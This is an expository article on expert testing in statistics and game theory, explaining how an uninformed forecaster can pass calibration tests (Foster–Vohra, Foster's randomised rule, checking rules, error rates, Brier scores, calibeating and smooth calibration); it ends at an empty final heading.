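# Testing self-proclaimed expert forecasters, and how ignorant ones can pass

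## The problem of testing a forecaster who may know nothing

Expert testing studies whether someone who does not know the probabilities of future events can tell, from a record of forecasts and outcomes, whether a forecaster knows them. The field combines statistics and game theory. Statisticians ordinarily test whether data fit a hypothesis. In expert testing, the hypothesis comes from a forecaster who has a fee or a reputation at stake and may have made it up. Olszewski (2015) calls this "strategic hypothesis testing" in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, a survey of the field. Much of the field grew out of a theorem that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998, which shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass calibration, a popular test of weather forecasts, whatever the weather turns out to be.

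### Alice, Bob and the long record

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe the problem using a forecaster, Bob, and a tester, Alice. Each period has one outcome, 1 (say, rain) or 0 (no rain). A data-generating process gives the true probability of rain after any history. Bob announces probabilities and claims that they are the true ones. He may be an informed expert, who knows the process and reports it honestly, or an uninformed forecaster, who knows nothing about the process but knows how Alice will test him and wants to pass. Alice does not know the process and cannot see which kind of forecaster Bob is. She fixes her test, Bob looks at it and makes his forecasts, and the data then determine whether she rejects him.

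Alice assumes nothing about the process. This is unusual, because statisticians nearly always assume some form of independence or stability. Olszewski and Sandroni defend her approach on two grounds. First, it is very hard to show that a quantity such as inflation follows any of the well-behaved processes in textbooks. Second, if Alice knew, for example, that every day had the same chance of rain, independent of the other days, she could estimate that chance from the data and would not need Bob.

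Suppose Bob gives rain a 25% chance and it rains. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) opens with the question of whether he was wrong. One day's weather can't settle this, because a single outcome can contradict only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. If the chance of rain really is 25%, even an informed expert will see rain after one such forecast in four.

Long records are useful because they can give Alice good reason to reject a forecaster. If Bob announces a 25% chance of rain every morning for 100 days, knowing all that has happened so far, his forecasts imply that the days are independent and that the chance of 60 or more wet days is below one in a hundred billion. If 60 days are wet, Alice can reasonably reject him.

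### Theories, tests and manipulation

A forecast is a single probability announced for the next outcome. A theory is a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history, including histories that never happen. A theory f takes any finite string s of 0s and 1s and returns a number f(s) between 0 and 1, the probability that the next outcome is 1. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities f gives to each outcome in turn. For example, if f gives rain probability 0.5 on the first day and 0.8 after a wet first day, two wet days have probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. P_f denotes the probabilities calculated from f.

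A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns a theory (or just the forecasts) and the outcomes into pass or fail. Let T(f) stand for the set of histories at which Alice rejects f. A test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if the informed expert fails with probability at most ε, whatever the data-generating process:

P_f(T(f)) ≤ ε for every theory f.

A test is *manipulable* if an uninformed forecaster can pass it with high probability on every sequence of outcomes, by choosing his forecasts at random in a suitable way. (Olszewski and Sandroni write that such a test "can be ignorantly passed".) If ζ is the lottery by which Bob picks his theory, he needs

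ζ({f : s is in T(f)}) ≤ ε for every finite history s.

The informed expert's chance of failing comes from randomness in the weather, while the uninformed forecaster's comes only from how he randomizes his forecasts. Whatever the weather, the uninformed forecaster fails with probability at most ε.

Olszewski and Sandroni give a small example of a test that Bob can pass without rolling dice. Alice compares Bob's average forecast with the overall frequency of rain, and rejects him if the two are still far apart after many days. Bob keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the outcomes. He forecasts 1 when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive, and 0.5 when it is zero. A forecast of 1 adds either 0 or 1 to the total, and a forecast of 0 subtracts either 0 or 1, so the total always stays within 0.5 of zero. After 100 days, his average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency of rain.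 Alice might have thought the test reasonable because an informed expert passes it too.

### Risk, uncertainty and the worst case

Economists speak of risk when people know the odds and uncertainty when they do not. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard illustration, from 1961, some people would rather draw from an urn in which they know that half the balls win than from one whose contents they do not know. An informed expert faces risk, and Alice hopes Bob can turn her uncertainty into risk by telling her the odds. Even learning from him that all sequences of a given length were equally likely could be useful, because she would then stop looking for patterns.

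The uninformed forecaster is judged by the worst case over all sequences. Treating all sequences as equally likely would not represent his ignorance, because it would mean believing that every day is a fair coin toss, which implies that the frequency of rain will settle near one half. Someone who knows nothing has no grounds for that belief. A guarantee that holds on every sequence also holds for every data-generating process, since a process only determines how likely each sequence is.

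In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a worst-case decision rule: value a choice at its lowest expected payoff over all the probabilities one considers possible. This rule makes Bob as cautious as possible, so if he is willing to take the test under it, a bolder Bob will be too. Olszewski and Sandroni do not present it as a realistic picture of a charlatan. Worst-case reasoning is less impressive when it favours Alice. Calling a test non-manipulable means only that, however Bob randomises, there is some history on which he is likely to fail, and that history may never occur.

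*Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) explains why randomising helps Bob. He knows the odds of his own dice, even though he doesn't know the odds of rain. With the right lottery over announcements, his chance of success is acceptable whether it rains or not, so his ignorance about the rain no longer matters to him.

### Calibration and scores

The statistician Dawid gave the usual definition of calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* in 1982. A rain forecaster is well calibrated if, for every probability p that he used, the fraction of rainy days among those with a forecast close to p is itself close to p. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had reported in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters are mostly well calibrated.

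Dawid also proved that anyone who forecasts from a fixed set of probabilities is certain, according to those probabilities, to be calibrated in the long run. An expert who knows the true probabilities therefore passes, whatever the process. Pomatto notes in *Calibration and Approachability* that the test is attractive because Alice, the tester, needs no theory of her own about the weather.

To measure calibration over t days, let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p and r(p) the fraction of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is

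C = Σ_p (n(p)/t) × (r(p) − p)²,

the squared gap between frequency and forecast, weighted by how often the forecaster used each value. Zero is perfect. If Bob announces 70% on half the days and it rains on 40% of them, while his 20% forecasts on the other half are exactly right, his score is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045.

Dawid warned that calibration is not enough to make forecasts good, since a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain has it too. Let the weather alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and compare three forecasters over an even number of days:

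| Forecasts | Calibration score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The forecaster who always announces 0.5 and the one who predicts every day correctly are both perfectly calibrated. The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would still prefer that forecaster to the one who always announces 0.5.

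The other two columns hold the scores that separate them. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)². It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who remarked that the checking of weather forecasts had by then been controversial for over half a century. The logarithmic score is the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened), here with natural logarithms; a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinitely bad score. Lower is better on both. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out: the honest report, and no other, has the best expected score. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the true chance is q and Bob reports p, his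 expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q.

In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart use the fact that the Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and refinement, which is the average variance of the weather within each group of days that share a forecast. The forecaster who always announces 0.5 puts wet and dry days into one group, with variance 0.25. The forecaster who announces 0.1 on dry days and 0.9 on wet days separates them perfectly, and has a Brier score of only 0.01 because each forecast is off by 0.1. Foster and Hart conclude that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that the logarithmic score also splits into calibration and refinement.

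That is good advice for ranking two people who forecast the same events, but it does not give Alice a pass mark for Bob alone, because the term q(1 − q) depends on the weather and no forecaster can remove it. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect against a fair coin, but a poor result against weather that alternates. Foster and Vohra had already made the same objection to the logarithmic score. Its lowest attainable long-run value is the entropy of the process, which measures how unpredictable the process is, and Alice would have to know that value in advance.

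### Two tools

Most results in the field rely on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In the game of matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin; the matcher wins if both show the same face, and the opponent wins otherwise. If the matcher knew the probability that the opponent picks heads, he could always choose a face that wins at least half the time. The theorem implies that he also has a single mixed strategy, meaning a way of choosing at random, that wins at least half the time whatever the opponent does. In this game, that strategy is to toss the coin. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, stresses how strange this step is as logic, since having a good reply to each strategy does not generally imply having one reply that is good against all of them. The step is valid when each player has finitely many pure (non-random) strategies and may randomise among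 them. Without randomising it fails even in matching pennies, because a matcher who sees the opponent's coin can always win, but no fixed choice of face beats both heads and tails. Extensions to infinite games, such as Ky Fan's of 1953, require important further conditions.

The likelihood ratio of theory B to theory A is the probability B gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability A gave to them. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit, believes B, and bets every day at the odds A implies. If A is true, these bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. It still cannot exceed 1 if the gambler quits on reaching K units, so the chance of ever reaching K is at most 1/K. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.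 Suppose A gives 0.5 every day, B gives 0.1 and 0.9 in turn, and the weather alternates as B expects. The ratio grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 a day and passes 20 on the sixth day. If A were true, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%. Alice can therefore check the ratio every day, reject A as soon as it reaches 20, and still pass a true theory with probability at least 95%, provided she chose B before seeing the data.

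### The assumptions that matter

The results that follow depend on five assumptions, and most ways of defeating an uninformed forecaster work by dropping one of them.

The assumption is that Bob knows the test, or at least the odds with which Alice picks it. Olszewski and Sandroni show that this assumption cannot be dropped entirely. However Bob randomises, there is a test that passes true forecasts at least half the time and a history on which he is almost sure to fail it.

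The test passes any expert who reports the true theory, whichever theory that is, so Alice can't rule out a theory before the data come in. She can relax this requirement by accepting only theories from a permitted class, but then she will turn away an honest expert whose correct theory lies outside it.

If Bob gives one forecast a day, Alice sees only his realised forecasts, those he actually made. She never learns what he would have forecast had the weather been different, so her test must be *prequential*, meaning that it uses only the realised forecasts and the outcomes. A prequential test that delivers any rejection at a finite date is also *future-independent*: if two theories have agreed on every forecast so far, it must by today have rejected both or neither, even if their later forecasts differ.

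The argument assumes that Bob can do unlimited computation. The minimax theorem proves that a suitable lottery exists, but it doesn't show how to find one or limit how much computation Bob may need to do so.

Alice is testing only one forecaster, Bob. Adding a rival would not necessarily help her. Foster and Vohra point out that if Bob knows the rival's method and how Alice will compare the two, the comparison is just another test that he knows.

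## How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Bob can pass many tests by making each day's error offset earlier ones. His rule for the average-forecast test from Olszewski and Sandroni does this by keeping the running total of forecasts minus outcomes within 0.5 of zero. With the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1 it works out as follows:

| Day | Total before | Forecast | Outcome | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
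| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

After the first day the total is always −0.5 or 0.5, so after m days his average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by 0.5/m. Here, after four days, his average forecast is 0.625 and the frequency of rain is 0.75, a difference of 0.5/4 = 0.125.

Alice can catch this trick by testing calibration. Bob announced 1 on two days, but it rained on only one of them, and he announced 0 on one day when it rained. His calibration score is a poor 0.44. His errors cancelled in the simpler test only because it combined all the days. To be calibrated, he has to make them cancel separately for each forecast value he uses.

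### Why a fixed rule fails

Dawid proved that an informed expert will be calibrated not only on the full record but also on days picked out by any method that chooses each day before its weather is seen. If the forecaster's probabilities are the true ones and the checker picks infinitely many days, then with probability one the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinks to zero. Dawid saw that this is awkward for ordinary forecasters, because anyone who takes all their forecasts from one fixed set of probabilities "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however bad the record looks.

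Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some set of probabilities would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out by letting the chance of rain depend on the forecast. When the forecast x is at most 0.5, the chance of rain is x + 0.5; when x is higher, the chance is 1 − x. A forecast of 0.3 makes the chance of rain 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. No forecast equals the chance it produces, so the frequencies of rain never settle at the forecasts.

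Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an even simpler sequence, in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5. Suppose Bob starts with 0.5 and then each day announces the frequency of rain so far. His first six forecasts are 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and the weather is dry, wet, dry, wet, dry, wet. It never rains when he announces 0.5 and always rains when he announces less. Whatever rule Bob uses, every forecast will be wrong by at least 0.5 on this kind of sequence. A deterministic rule gives one forecast after each history, so anyone who knows the rule can write out the whole bad sequence before Bob makes his first forecast. Mannor and Stoltz (2010) note in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* that Oakes and Dawid both showed that a forecaster has to randomise to be calibrated on every sequence.

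### The minimax proof

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes a game in which Nature picks the data and the forecaster picks a method. The forecaster wins if he may randomise; otherwise Nature wins. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the 1991 technical report.

Hart found a short proof in 1995 and later published a version that also counts the days Bob needs. Let T be the number of days. Bob chooses his forecasts from k values spaced 1/k apart: 1/(2k), 3/(2k), and so on up to (2k − 1)/(2k). Hart measures miscalibration by the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency,

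K = Σ_p (n(p)/T) × |r(p) − p|,

where n(p) is again the number of days with forecast p and r(p) the fraction of them that were wet. The squared score C from before always lies between K² and K, so if K is small, C is too.

Suppose for now that Bob knows Nature's strategy in advance. The strategy may be random and may depend on past weather and forecasts, but Bob can still work out the chance q of rain on the next day after any history. He forecasts the grid value nearest to q.

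His record can then go wrong through rounding or luck. His forecast is never more than 1/(2k) from q, so rounding adds at most 1/(2k) to K. Luck makes the number of wet days among the n days on which he announced a given value differ from the sum of their q's by a random amount with mean zero and variance at most n/4, so typically by no more than ½√n. The sum of these differences over all k values is largest when Bob uses each value equally often, on T/k days, and is then k × ½√(T/k) = ½√(kT). Dividing by T gives ½√(k/T), which equals 1/(2k) when T = k³. After k³ days, the expected value of K is therefore at most 1/(2k) + 1/(2k) = 1/k.

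So Bob has a good reply to every strategy that Nature could announce. The game is finite because it has finitely many days and possible forecasts. By the minimax theorem, Bob therefore has a single mixed strategy that keeps the expected K at or below 1/k even when Nature doesn't announce its strategy. A thousand days are enough for an expected gap of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days for at most 1 point.

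A small expected gap also gives Bob a high chance of passing. By Markov's inequality, the chance that K exceeds 0.1 is at most the expected value of K divided by 0.1. With k = 200 and 8 million days, that is 0.005/0.1 = 5%, so he passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence. This bound is crude but enough to show that the calibration test is manipulable.

The proof uses very little about calibration, mainly that a forecaster who knows the odds can do well at it. Alvaro Sandroni later extended the argument to almost any test of a forecasting record. But the proof doesn't tell Bob what to do. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra count the forecaster's pure strategies in such a game. With ten days and the eleven forecasts 0, 0.1, ..., 1, there are 11 to the power 1,023, so Bob can't find his mixed strategy by listing them.

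### A rule Bob can follow by hand

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a rule simple enough to follow with pencil and paper. Bob divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and announces only their midpoints. With m = 5 these are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the forecast 0.5 stands for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. A forecast is in order if the frequency of rain on the days when Bob used it lies in its interval, or if he has never used it. If the frequency is above the interval, the forecast has an excess, equal to the distance between the frequency and the interval's upper end times the share of all days on which he used the forecast. If the frequency is below the interval, the forecast has a deficit, measured the same way from the lower end.

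Each day Bob does the following:

1. If any forecast is in order, he announces it.
2. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has an excess e and the upper has a deficit d. He announces the upper one with probability e/(d + e) and the lower one with probability d/(d + e).

Foster's article misprints the weights, and these are the corrected ones from Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical calibration*.

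Bob can always find such a pair. If every forecast has an excess or a deficit, the lowest must have an excess, because no frequency is below 0, and the highest must have a deficit, because no frequency is above 1. Somewhere between the lowest and the highest, an excess must therefore be followed directly by a deficit.

Here are eight days with m = 5. When several forecasts are in order, Bob takes the lowest.

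| Day | Bob's choice | Announced | Outcome | Record of that forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 (unused) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 wet day of 1: excess |
| 2 | 0.3 (unused) | 0.3 | 1 | 1 of 1: excess |
| 3 | 0.5 (unused) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 of 1: deficit |
| 4 | 0.7 (unused) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 of 1: deficit |
| 5 | 0.9 (unused) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 of 1: deficit |
| 6 | 0.3 (40%) or 0.5 (60%) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 of 2: in order |
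| 7 | 0.5 (in order) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 of 3: excess |
| 8 | 0.5 (75%) or 0.7 (25%) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 of 4: in order |

By day 6 no forecast is in order. The excess changes to a deficit between 0.3 and 0.5, whose intervals meet at 0.4. The excess at 0.3 is (1 − 0.4) × 1/5 = 0.12 and the deficit at 0.5 is (0.4 − 0) × 1/5 = 0.08, so Bob announces 0.5 with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 60%.

To see why these weights work, multiply both errors by the five days so far: the excess at 0.3 is 0.6 and the deficit at 0.5 is 0.4. If it rains on day 6, then either Bob has announced 0.5 and the deficit there falls by 0.6, or he has announced 0.3 and the excess there grows by 0.6. Now look at the sum of the squared errors. To a first approximation, a small change in an error changes its square by twice the error times the change. Leaving out the factor of two, the expected change is

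0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.6 × (+0.6) = 0.

If the day is dry, the deficit grows by 0.4 or the excess falls by 0.4, and the two terms cancel again, leaving only the square of the day's change, which is at most 1. After T days the expected sum of squares is therefore at most T, so the errors add up to at most √(mT) on average. Per day that is √(m/T), which shrinks to zero as the record grows. In the long run K is no more than half the width of an interval, or 1/(2m).

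Foster's own proof relies on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers. Blackwell gave conditions under which a player can steer the list's average over many rounds towards a target set, whatever the opponent does. In Foster's proof, the list contains all the excesses and deficits, and the target set consists of the lists with no positive numbers.

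After eight days Bob's record is still poor, with K = 0.4, because he has used four of the forecasts only once and missed badly each time. These misses matter less as the record gets longer.

The rule requires no understanding of the weather. As Carvajal describes it, the forecaster learns nothing about the future from the past and only makes up for his own past errors. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", since Bob chooses today's forecast to repair his old record. Their version is even simpler. For each forecast x on a grid, Bob looks at the days when he announced x and computes the number that were wet minus the number that x implied. If this gap is zero for some forecast, he announces that forecast. Otherwise he randomises between two neighbouring forecasts whose gaps have opposite signs, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of the gaps.

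Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration in public forecasts should not surprise anyone, because it is so easy to achieve for yes-or-no events. Their example is the website FiveThirtyEight, which by June 2019 had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events, of which 9% happened. They do not accuse such forecasters of hedging on purpose, and note that testers also judge them by the Brier score.

### What the randomisation hides

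Foster points out that his rule hides only the last digit of the forecast. With m = 100, Bob might choose at random between 0.405 and 0.415, a difference that hardly any users of the forecast would care about.

Bob has to hide that digit from whatever determines the outcome. Alice can see the forecast as soon as he makes it. An adversary who picks the weather can know his rule, his past forecasts and today's odds, but must not see today's draw before choosing. Otherwise the adversary could make it rain exactly when the announced number is below 50%, and Bob would fail as surely as a forecaster who never randomises. This condition holds for rain, because clouds do not react to forecasts. It may not hold for a published forecast of a bank run or an election, because people may read the number and then act on it.

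Bob also can't avoid the dice by announcing the average of his two candidates, which on day 6 would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. Mannor and Stoltz explain that this would make the method a deterministic rule, which some sequence defeats. It would also stop the repair from working, because a day with a forecast of 0.42 doesn't change the records of 0.3 and 0.5.

### Checking more patterns

Alice could respond by looking for patterns that calibration misses. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra use weather that alternates for ever between two dry days and two rainy days, with a forecast of 0.5 every day. The forecasts are calibrated overall, and also on the odd days alone and on the even days alone, since it rains half the time in each case. But a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry days will find that it rained on all of them, despite the forecast of 0.5.

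Alice uses a *checking rule* to decide from past outcomes whether to mark the coming day. She compares forecasts with observed frequencies on the marked days only. She can also narrow a rule to the marked days on which the forecast fell in some range. Dawid's theorem implies that an informed expert passes any such check, so Alice can add rules without being unfair to honest experts.

Bob can pass them too. Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that a forecaster can satisfy any countable list of checking rules based on outcomes, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this in 2003 to rules that also use the forecasts. Their method works on every infinite sequence. The list of all computer programs is countable, so Bob can satisfy every checking rule that a computer could carry out. The minimax argument suggests why this is possible for a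 finite list. If Bob knew Nature's strategy, he could report the true chances and do well on all the rules at once. With an infinite list he can, roughly speaking, take on the rules a few at a time, because the early days do not affect a long-run average. However, there is no fixed date by which he will satisfy them all.

Bob would need real knowledge to satisfy every possible rule. Suppose that on infinitely many days the true chance of rain is more than 10 percentage points above his forecast. His theory and the data-generating process both depend only on the past, so some checking rule selects exactly these days. On them it rains at least 10 points more often than he says, so he fails that rule. The same argument works for forecasts that are too high and for margins smaller than 10 points. To pass each rule with probability one, Bob would need his forecasts to converge to the true probabilities,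 a property called *merging*. According to Foster and Vohra, merging guarantees that at some distant date the forecasts will agree with future outcomes, while calibration guarantees only that they will agree with past ones.

Foster and Vohra conclude that a test with uncountably many rules could tell an informed expert from an ignorant one, but Alice can't carry out such a test on a single record. Suppose every day is a fair coin toss and an informed expert always announces 0.5. Whatever sequence comes up, some rule marks exactly its wet days, and the expert fails that rule. Alice would have to choose the right rule beforehand, which would require knowing the process.

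### How fast Bob can do it

How long a record Bob needs depends on how quickly he can reduce his errors. Researchers usually bound the total error, T × K. The minimax proof gives a bound of T^(2/3), since K is at most 1/k after k³ days. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains the exponent as a balance between two sources of error. With m possible forecasts, luck contributes about √(mT) and rounding about T/m, and choosing m = T^(1/3) makes both about T^(2/3).

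For more than two decades nobody improved on this. In 2025 Yuval Dagan and colleagues proved that Bob can achieve a slightly smaller exponent, without saying how much smaller. The best explicit figure, T^0.662942288, comes from Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. In the other direction, Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant showed in 2021 that no forecaster can guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than T^0.528, and Dagan and colleagues raised this to T^0.54389. For a million days, and ignoring constant factors, the bounds are:

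| Bound | Total error over 1,000,000 days |
| --- | --- |
| Minimax proof, T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Best explicit guarantee, T^0.66294 | about 9,500 |
| Best lower bound, T^0.54389 | about 1,800 |

The recent progress therefore matters more for theory than for Bob. Dagan and colleagues also used a minimax step that gives no practical method. Zhang supplied a method whose running time is proportional to T^(7/2) log T. That is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but it comes to about 10^22 steps for a million days.

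These faster methods depend on forecasts that Bob would know to be wrong if he knew the true chance of rain. Suppose it has rained on more than 70% of the days when he announced 0.7, and he knows that today's chance is 0.4. Announcing 0.7 again helps offset the earlier excess of rain, because rain is less likely today than he forecasts. The proofs first assume that Bob knows the true chance and can misreport it in this way, then drop the assumption that he knows it.

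A forecaster who does this can even look better than an honest expert. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, study a measure that treats nearly equal forecasts as the same. If each of T days is a fair coin toss, an expert who always announces 0.5 has a total error of about √T by this measure. Qiao and Letian Zheng found in 2024 that someone who adjusts each forecast slightly to offset past errors can keep the total to a power of log T, which is far smaller.

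The lowest total error a forecaster can guarantee on this smoother measure is now known to be of order √T. Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can achieve this on any sequence, and Ji and Gu proved that no one can guarantee less. Their proof uses an adversary that penalizes shading by raising the chance of rain whenever it has rained more than Bob forecast, and lowering it when it has rained less. Once the accumulated error reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same weather every day so that Bob can never cancel the error. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published a rule in 2025 that comes close to this limit, and it is deterministic, so Bob doesn't have to hide anything. On every sequence, its forecasts are within a total of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated record. Over 10,000 days that is at most 201, or about 0.02 a day.

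If Alice uses the lower bounds to set a pass mark for expected error that Bob can't be sure of reaching, then for some data-generating process it is also too strict for an expert who knows the true probabilities. This is because, by the minimax theorem, the smallest expected error that Bob can guarantee without knowing Nature's strategy equals the smallest that a forecaster who knows it can achieve in the worst case for that forecaster.

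## Whether a better measure of calibration removes the problem

Alice might think Bob passed because of how the calibration score works. It only compares each forecast value with how often it rained on the days he used that value, and a forecaster can make these match by offsetting old errors. With a finer measure, he might fail.

### How well the forecasts sort the days

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score C and refinement, R. To see why, take the days with forecast p, of which a fraction r(p) were wet. Their average squared error is

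(r(p) − p)² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

Averaged over all forecast values, the first term gives C and the second, the variance of the weather within each group, gives R.

In the alternating weather 0, 1, 0, 1, the forecaster who is right every day and the one who always announces 0.5 both have C = 0, but R is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Refinement shows whether a forecaster has noticed a pattern. In an example from Foster and Hart, rain usually lasts exactly two days, so the day after a first wet day is also wet with probability 90%. If a forecaster uses a separate forecast for the days that follow a first wet day, the variance of the outcomes on those days is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

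Alice can't test Bob on refinement alone, because it depends only on how his forecasts group the days. If he announces a slightly different number every day, each group contains one day and R is zero. All of his error then counts as calibration error, so she has to look at the sum of the two.

The sum still doesn't give her a pass mark that separates experts from ignorant forecasters. A test that passes forecasters who know the true probabilities has to accept a score of about 0.25, because the weather might be as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. But anyone who announces 0.5 every day scores exactly 0.25, whatever the weather turns out to be.

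### Improving on an expert without knowing the subject

Bob can do better than 0.25 if he can see someone else's forecasts first. Suppose a second forecaster, Carol, announces hers each morning before he does. Bob looks up the earlier days on which Carol announced the same number and announces the frequency of rain on those days. If the number is new, he announces anything he likes. Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*, because Bob beats Carol's Brier score by her calibration score. If Carol uses m different numbers over t days, then on every sequence of weather and forecasts

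Bob's Brier score ≤ Carol's Brier score − Carol's calibration score + m(ln t + 1)/t.

The last term is the extra error from learning the averages as he goes. On the i-th day of a group, using the average so far instead of the final average adds at most 1/i to the total squared error, and these fractions add up to roughly the logarithm of the number of days in the group. With ten forecast values and 10,000 days, the term is about 0.01.

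Suppose the weather alternates and Carol has noticed, but is too timid with her numbers:

| Day | Carol | Bob | Weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

From the third day on, Bob is always right. After 100 days his Brier score is 0.005 and Carol's is 0.125, although only she knew anything about the weather. Bob copied the way she sorted the days and corrected her numbers. If she had announced 0.5 every day, he would have had no sorting to copy, and if her numbers had been right, he could not have improved on them this way.

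*Calibeating Made Simple* shows that calibeating is as hard as regret minimisation, a standard machine learning problem in which a learner tries to do nearly as well as the best single forecast chosen in hindsight. To calibeat Carol, Bob runs a separate learner for each number she uses. He can also copy from N forecasters at once and match the best-sorted of them, which adds only about log N to his total error.

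Changing the score doesn't help Alice much. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that forecasts calibrated in the ordinary sense are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. They also construct forecasts that calibeat a rival under the Brier score but not under another proper score. But Bob's simple look-up rule still works for every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast.

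### Treating nearby forecasts alike

A different fault of ordinary calibration is that it scores forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example in which a forecaster announces 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are wet, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are wet. The average gap K is about 0.33, which is very bad, even though every forecast was practically 30% and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%.

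Smooth calibration combines such days. In a common version, the error is

S = (1/T) × max |Σ w(p_t)(x_t − p_t)|,

where p_t is the forecast and x_t the outcome on day t. The maximum is over all ways of giving each forecast p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, provided that two forecasts never differ in weight by more than they differ in value. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey, dropping this last condition gives back ordinary K. In the 30% example the two groups get nearly the same weight, their errors cancel, and S is almost zero.

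Smoothing makes Bob's job easier. Foster and Hart constructed a deterministic rule that is smoothly calibrated on every sequence and uses only a fixed number of recent days. Because the rule isn't random, Bob can pass even if people read his forecast before they decide what to do. Against the adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, Bob can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The weather then alternates too, so it rains on half the days with forecasts near 50%.

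The main drawback of smoothing is that small differences in a forecast can change what people do. A traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% would be wrong every day. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that forecasts within an average distance ε of perfect calibration can be adjusted until their ordinary error is of order √ε, and that no adjustment guarantees a better order. A distance of 0.01 may therefore leave an error of around 0.1. Foster and Hart reply that people can switch gradually between actions when the forecast is close to their cutoff. If the traveller tossed a coin whenever the forecast was near 50%, she would be wrong only half the time, as the forecasts imply.

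Smoothing can also add computing time. Hazan and Kakade (2012) show in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that, for events with many possible outcomes, a fast method for achieving high precision on a closely related measure would also give a fast method for finding approximate Nash equilibria of games. Most computer scientists think no fast method for finding these equilibria exists. This obstacle does not arise for events with only two possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain.

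### Making honesty the best policy

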